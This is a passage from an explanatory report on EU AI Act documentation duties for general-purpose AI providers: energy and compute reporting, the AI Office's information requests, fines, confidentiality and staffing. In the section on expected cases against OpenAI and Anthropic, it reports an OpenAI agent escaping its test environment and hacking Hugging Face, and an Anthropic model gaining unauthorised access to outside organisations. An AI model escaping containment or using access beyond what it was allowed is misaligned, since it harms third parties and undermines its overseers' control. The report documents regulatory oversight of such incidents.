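The last two rows describe the same training run. The higher figure includes the memory, ordinary processors, network cards and fans that the chips need to work. A provider could enter either number in the form and explain its choice in the recommended 100 words. If one company counted only the energy used by its chips and a competitor counted the energy used by whole servers, the competitor would appear to use 86% more energy for identical work.

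The overhead is uncertain too. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) assumes, for its own model of AI use, that the overhead mostly lies between 1.05 and 1.40. Across that range, the figure for whole servers would run from about 6.0×10^3 to 8.0×10^3 MWh. The provider also has to decide whether to include failed runs, evaluations and idle chip time. The Commission has settled some of these questions for compute but none for energy.

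An official also cannot reliably convert one company's compute into energy and compare it with another's. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, but an operation on 8-bit numbers generally uses less energy than one on 16-bit numbers. Two models with the same total FLOP can therefore use quite different amounts of energy.

A provider with its own data centre can avoid some of this guesswork by reading its meters. But Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, points out that checking a figure for training energy often means trusting the developer's data. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov, Alves da Costa et al., 2025) reviews research on the subject and finds several standardised approaches to parts of the problem but no comprehensive method. Until providers use the same method, the AI Office can use the energy figures to track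 a company that counts the same way each time, but not to rank companies.

### Does the duty cover running the model?

It is unclear whether the energy figure in point 2(e) includes inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal and technical analysis, separates training, fine-tuning and inference, but the annex does not.

The item arguably covers training alone. Point 2 is mainly about how the provider developed the model, and the documentation must be ready when the model reaches the market, before the provider can know how much people will use it. A provider that lets users download the weights may never know how much they use the model.

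The argument for including inference in point 2(e) is that lawmakers left out the words "to train the model", which they used in point 2(d). A footnote in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also treats a model's energy consumption as the sum of training and inference. This seems the better reading, and the duty to keep the documentation up to date partly answers the objection about timing.

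For inference, however, the form requires a benchmarked amount of computation, in FLOP, rather than an energy figure. The provider also reports the task and hardware used for the test, such as generating 100,000 tokens on 64 Nvidia A100 chips. According to the footnote, inference energy depends on more than the model, so the form covers only the part that depends on the model alone. The invented model above would need about 2 × (7×10^10) × 10^5, or 1.4×10^16, FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens in any data centre, but the electricity used would vary with the chips, the cooling and the number of requests the servers handled together.

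Energy use also depends heavily on how people use a model. In Garland and Heneghan's model of AI use at Australian universities, the most demanding 10% of requests accounted for about 60% of the electricity. They also collected the few figures that companies have published: 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) for an average ChatGPT query, 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini text prompt, and a median of 0.31 Wh from Microsoft Research. These figures are not directly comparable, because the companies did not all count the same equipment, and an average can differ widely from a median when a few requests use most of the energy.

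The benchmark avoids these problems by omitting most of the information a regulator would want. Each provider chooses its own task, so the results are not comparable. Because the number of tokens is fixed, a model that answers in 200 tokens could have the same result as one that first generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning, even though the second could use a hundred times as much computation per question. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026), a review of eleven jurisdictions, found that rules on AI's environmental effects focus on training. It proposed mandatory disclosure of the energy that each model uses in inference.

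### The method that the Commission has not set

The Commission could settle most of these questions with a delegated act under Article 53(5). Kroet reports in *EU Commission aims to regulate environmental impact of AI through delegated act* that Commission officials described their plan at an online event in November 2024. Laura Jugel of the AI Office said that providers would start by tracking the energy used in training, while standards bodies looked for a way to make the documentation comparable. Her colleague Kilian Gross added, "Once we have the methodology, we can put this in a delegated act". Irina Orssich, another Commission official, recalled that energy had come up in the negotiations on the Act, but that "it was hardly possible to measure it".

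Under the plan, the law had to wait for a measurement method, which has been slow to arrive. Article 40 of the Act requires the Commission to ask standards bodies to work on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, among other things. Arcep (2025), the French telecoms regulator, welcomed the initiative and suggested that it include a common framework for measuring the environmental impact of AI systems. The Green Software Foundation notes that the Commission does not have to report on progress with these standards until August 2028.

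By early 2026 the Commission had also given energy reporting a lower priority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that put procedural rules for enforcement first and listed energy reporting among the "de-prioritised" items. It was unclear whether this ruled out a delegated act in 2026.

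The Commission nevertheless continued with a study of how to measure AI's energy use, and held a consultation for it from 7 April to 15 May 2026. *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Spencer Jones, 2026) reported that the Commission asked companies whether they could obtain data on numerical precision, power draw, the type and location of hardware, and data-centre overhead. Much the same details explain why the two energy figures in the worked example differ. The consultation covered both training and inference, and the AI Office promised to publish a summary of the answers, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

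The study is also meant to support a possible energy label for AI models. MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reported that the Commission lacked a legal basis for one under the AI Act. Article 53(5) lets the Commission decide how providers calculate figures for confidential documentation, whereas a label would make them publish the result. The Commission has approved a rating scheme for data centres under separate rules. That scheme could give a model provider a better figure for overhead, but it does not show how much of a data centre's electricity went into a particular model.

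There is no sign of a delegated act on measurement as of early December 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the end of an inquiry into the subject on 8 October. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, can encourage the Commission to act but cannot compel it.

### What companies publish

Outsiders cannot see the confidential documentation, but they can check how much of the same information companies publish. Researchers at Bundesdruckerei, the German state-owned company that prints passports and identity cards, did this as part of MÖVE, a comparison of language models for public authorities. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 models from 13 providers. The researchers drew up 21 questions from the Transparency Chapter and its form, and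 searched the providers' websites, model cards and technical publications for answers between March and May 2026. They gave two points for a clear answer and one for a partial answer, so the maximum score was 42.

The models scored between 18 and 38. Providers generally published a model's name, architecture and means of access, but the average score for compute and energy was 11.5% of the maximum. The researchers found no figure for training energy for 33 of the 39 models (84.6%), and no method of measurement for 79.5%.

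Signatories of the Code scored only slightly higher than other providers. They did better on information for customers, such as intended uses, but not on training data, compute or energy. Signing the Code was one of the criteria, which may explain part of their lead. The result is consistent with the Code, which reserves the compute and energy figures for officials.

The study measures what providers publish, and Annex XI does not require publication, so a low score does not show that a provider has broken the law. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, came out before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to prepare the documentation. Others may fall under the open-source exemption.

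The missing figures are still a practical problem for a public authority choosing a model. Dalerci and colleagues had to estimate inference energy from parameter count and answer length, and for many proprietary models they also had to assume the parameter count. Their estimates ranged from 0.647 to 40.6 Wh per query, a 63-fold difference.

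## How the AI Office has begun to ask for information (August to December 2026)

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to compel providers to hand over their technical documentation. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks later. News reports and a lawyer's account describe the subjects of these requests but do not say whether the AI Office asked any provider for Annex XI documentation.

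### How the documentation reaches a regulator

According to the European Commission, the AI Office treats informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. A provider may therefore hand over its documentation without a formal request.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission formally demand the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, along with any additional information needed to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may send the answer, but the provider remains fully responsible for its contents.

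National authorities have a longer route, set out in Article 75(3). Suppose an authority is investigating a recruitment tool and needs to know whether the developer of the underlying model looked for bias in the training data. The authority must first make all appropriate efforts to obtain the information itself. If it still cannot conclude its investigation, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant to whether the tool complies, so the authority may receive only a few extracts from the file.

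National authorities can use this route only to investigate high-risk AI systems, and the amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules for those systems. The rules for standalone systems, such as recruitment tools, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The authorities therefore have little reason to use Article 75(3) yet. Under Article 88, they can also ask the Commission to use its own powers if they need help with their tasks.

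### What can follow a poor answer

| Article | When the Commission can use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | The answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risks | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so |
| 93 | Where necessary and appropriate | Require the provider to comply or reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
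| 101 | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Impose a fine |

The Commission does not have to follow these steps in order, and it can fine a provider for a misleading answer alone. For example, if a provider reports 9×10^24 FLOP of training compute when it knows the true figure is 1.2×10^25, the Commission could fine it without first showing that it had neglected the duties for models with systemic risk.

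Article 101 sets a single maximum fine for all breaches by model providers, including failure to comply with information requests. It is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is €300 million for a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to comply with information requests, but those figures come from Article 99, which covers false answers to national authorities.

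Evaluations under Article 92 would help officials check only part of the documentation. They could count the parameters if they had access to the weights, and rerun a test if they had access to the model. But they couldn't reliably determine from either where the training data came from or how the provider cleaned it, so they would have to ask for more records under Article 91.

If a provider's documentation is incomplete, the obvious order under Article 93 is to complete it. The Commission can also hold a structured dialogue first and, where the concern is a systemic risk, make the provider's commitments binding. A recall would be out of proportion to a few missing entries in the documentation. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier did say on 11 September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*),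 but he was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own), not about documentation.

### The procedure and the right to be heard

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* details the procedure for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

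When the Commission requests access to evaluate a model, it must specify the technical means and a time limit. It can ask for access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at any level available to the provider's own employees. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could learn which tests the evaluators use and prepare its next model for them.

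The Commission can request information and use its other powers to investigate without opening proceedings, and decide later whether to start a case that could end in a fine. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to an infringement.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to send a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus supporting evidence. It can also see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. In its reply, the provider could argue, for example, that an item missing from its documentation did not apply to its model.

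The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If a breach continues, the period starts only when the breach ends, so a provider that never draws up its documentation cannot avoid a fine by waiting for the period to expire. A request for documentation restarts the five years, although the total normally cannot exceed ten. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it based its decision to close the case on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

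### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

The title resembles a term in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission can fine a company for answering a simple request falsely, but can fine it for not answering only after a formal decision. The AI Act makes no such distinction, but the Commission seems to plan a similar second step. If a provider does not answer, the Commission can send a new request and fine the provider if it still does not reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA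 de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, told Euractiv that week that the requests covered two subjects. The first was the safety and security of advanced models. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The second was copyright. The Commission contacted more than 30 companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

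Reports differ on which companies received which requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, gave more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia as the total for all the requests, not just those about copyright. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, wrote that the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. But Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests. In October, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, she said that the first requests had gone to providers of such models around the world. Both accounts can be true if the AI Office sent few requests about safety and many about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

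It is not known whether any of these requests demanded the Annex XI documentation. Regnier said the second strand covered "copyright and transparency issues". That could include the Model Documentation Form, which is part of the Code's Transparency Chapter, or it could mean only the public summary. Mätzler concludes that the AI Office expects providers to have drafted "the necessary documentation" by now, but it may not have asked for a copy. The questions about outside evaluators overlap with Section 2 of the annex, which covers evaluations and adversarial testing. The questions about protection against theft go beyond the annex.

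### The expected cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026. Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

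The cases concern incidents the companies disclosed in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin, citing Euronews, wrote that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc dates these requests to October, so they were probably separate from the August requests.

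According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. The reports mention no questions about technical documentation. They suggest instead that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers disagree about whether it can, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

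Once a provider places a model with systemic risk on the market, it must describe the model's evaluations under Section 2. Even if the lawyers are right that the exemption covers the tests themselves, the Commission could arguably still ask for that description. It could then fine the provider for leaving out a relevant failure, though not for how it ran the test.

### The argument over secrecy

Under Article 78 of the Act, the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply it must protect trade secrets. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, a limit the Code repeats. They must keep the data secure and delete it once they no longer need it.

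Providers still fear leaks, and their concern is serious. The documentation for a frontier model includes its architecture, exact size, data sources and the reasons for the main training choices. A company may have spent months on expensive experiments to settle these choices, and a competitor that saw the results could skip the experiments. A detailed account of adversarial testing could also show an attacker which safeguards are weak. Penalties could not make leaked information secret again. Confidentiality may also improve the documentation, since a company has less reason to be vague if it trusts the AI Office to keep its answers private.

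The number of people who could read the documents adds to the worry. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, including members of its 60-member Scientific Panel. According to the Commission, most panel members work in academia and all have signed a declaration of confidentiality. If a case leads to preliminary findings, lawyers and technical experts hired by the accused company can normally see the unredacted file, which may contain competitors' documents. The implementing regulation bars these lawyers and experts from passing the documents on. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, but the regulation does not forbid the move.

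Rightsholders and researchers object that only regulators can check the documentation. A publisher might recognise a pirated collection of its books in a list of data sources when an official would not. An independent engineer might notice that a company's compute and energy figures are inconsistent. An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her books cannot consult the confidential file, and the AI Office may never request it.

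The public summary of training data gives outsiders some reason for distrust. Euractiv reported that many developers had published little or no information. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that leading commercial developers gave broad descriptions, while open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed templates. Companies may be more candid in private, as their argument for secrecy implies, but outsiders cannot check.

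Outsiders also have few ways to prompt a check. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office has opened a channel where downstream providers can report problems with models, and a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI companies. Its general complaint tool covers providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The announcement mentions no similar tool for authors or researchers who want to complain about a model.

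The case for secrecy is much stronger for some items than for others. A leaked description of failed safeguards could do harm. A total for training energy would give a competitor little to copy, yet most providers in the MÖVE study did not publish one. Data sources are the hardest item because the details rightsholders most need are among those providers most want to protect. An independent auditor could check a sample of the sources without publishing the list, but the Code does not require such an audit.

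### Who checks the answers

If the public cannot check the documentation, it matters more whether the AI Office has the staff to do so. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. Other figures are similar. A Commission official told Soares (2026) that the AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34, out of 145 staff in all (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

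Around 70 people therefore deal with more than 30 model providers, as well as the AI systems that the July amendments assigned to the AI Office. Completed forms are short, so staff can probably read all the documentation they request and catch simple inconsistencies, such as a compute figure that does not fit the model's size. Verifying how a company filtered trillions of tokens would take far longer and require samples of the data and the company's own records. The AI Office could do that for a few models, but probably not for all of them.

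Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers that develop the most capable models. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent the worst harms, but it would leave most other providers' documentation unchecked, including much of what matters to rightsholders, because a company can infringe copyright with a small model as easily as with a large one.

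More staff may arrive in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 contract posts for enforcement, subject to the budget, with initial contracts of one year. The specialists sought include model auditors and people who understand the chips and data centres used for training, who would help with the compute and energy figures. Recruiting them may be difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blamed earlier vacancies on low pay and slow procedures. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The whole AI Office employs fewer people than that now.
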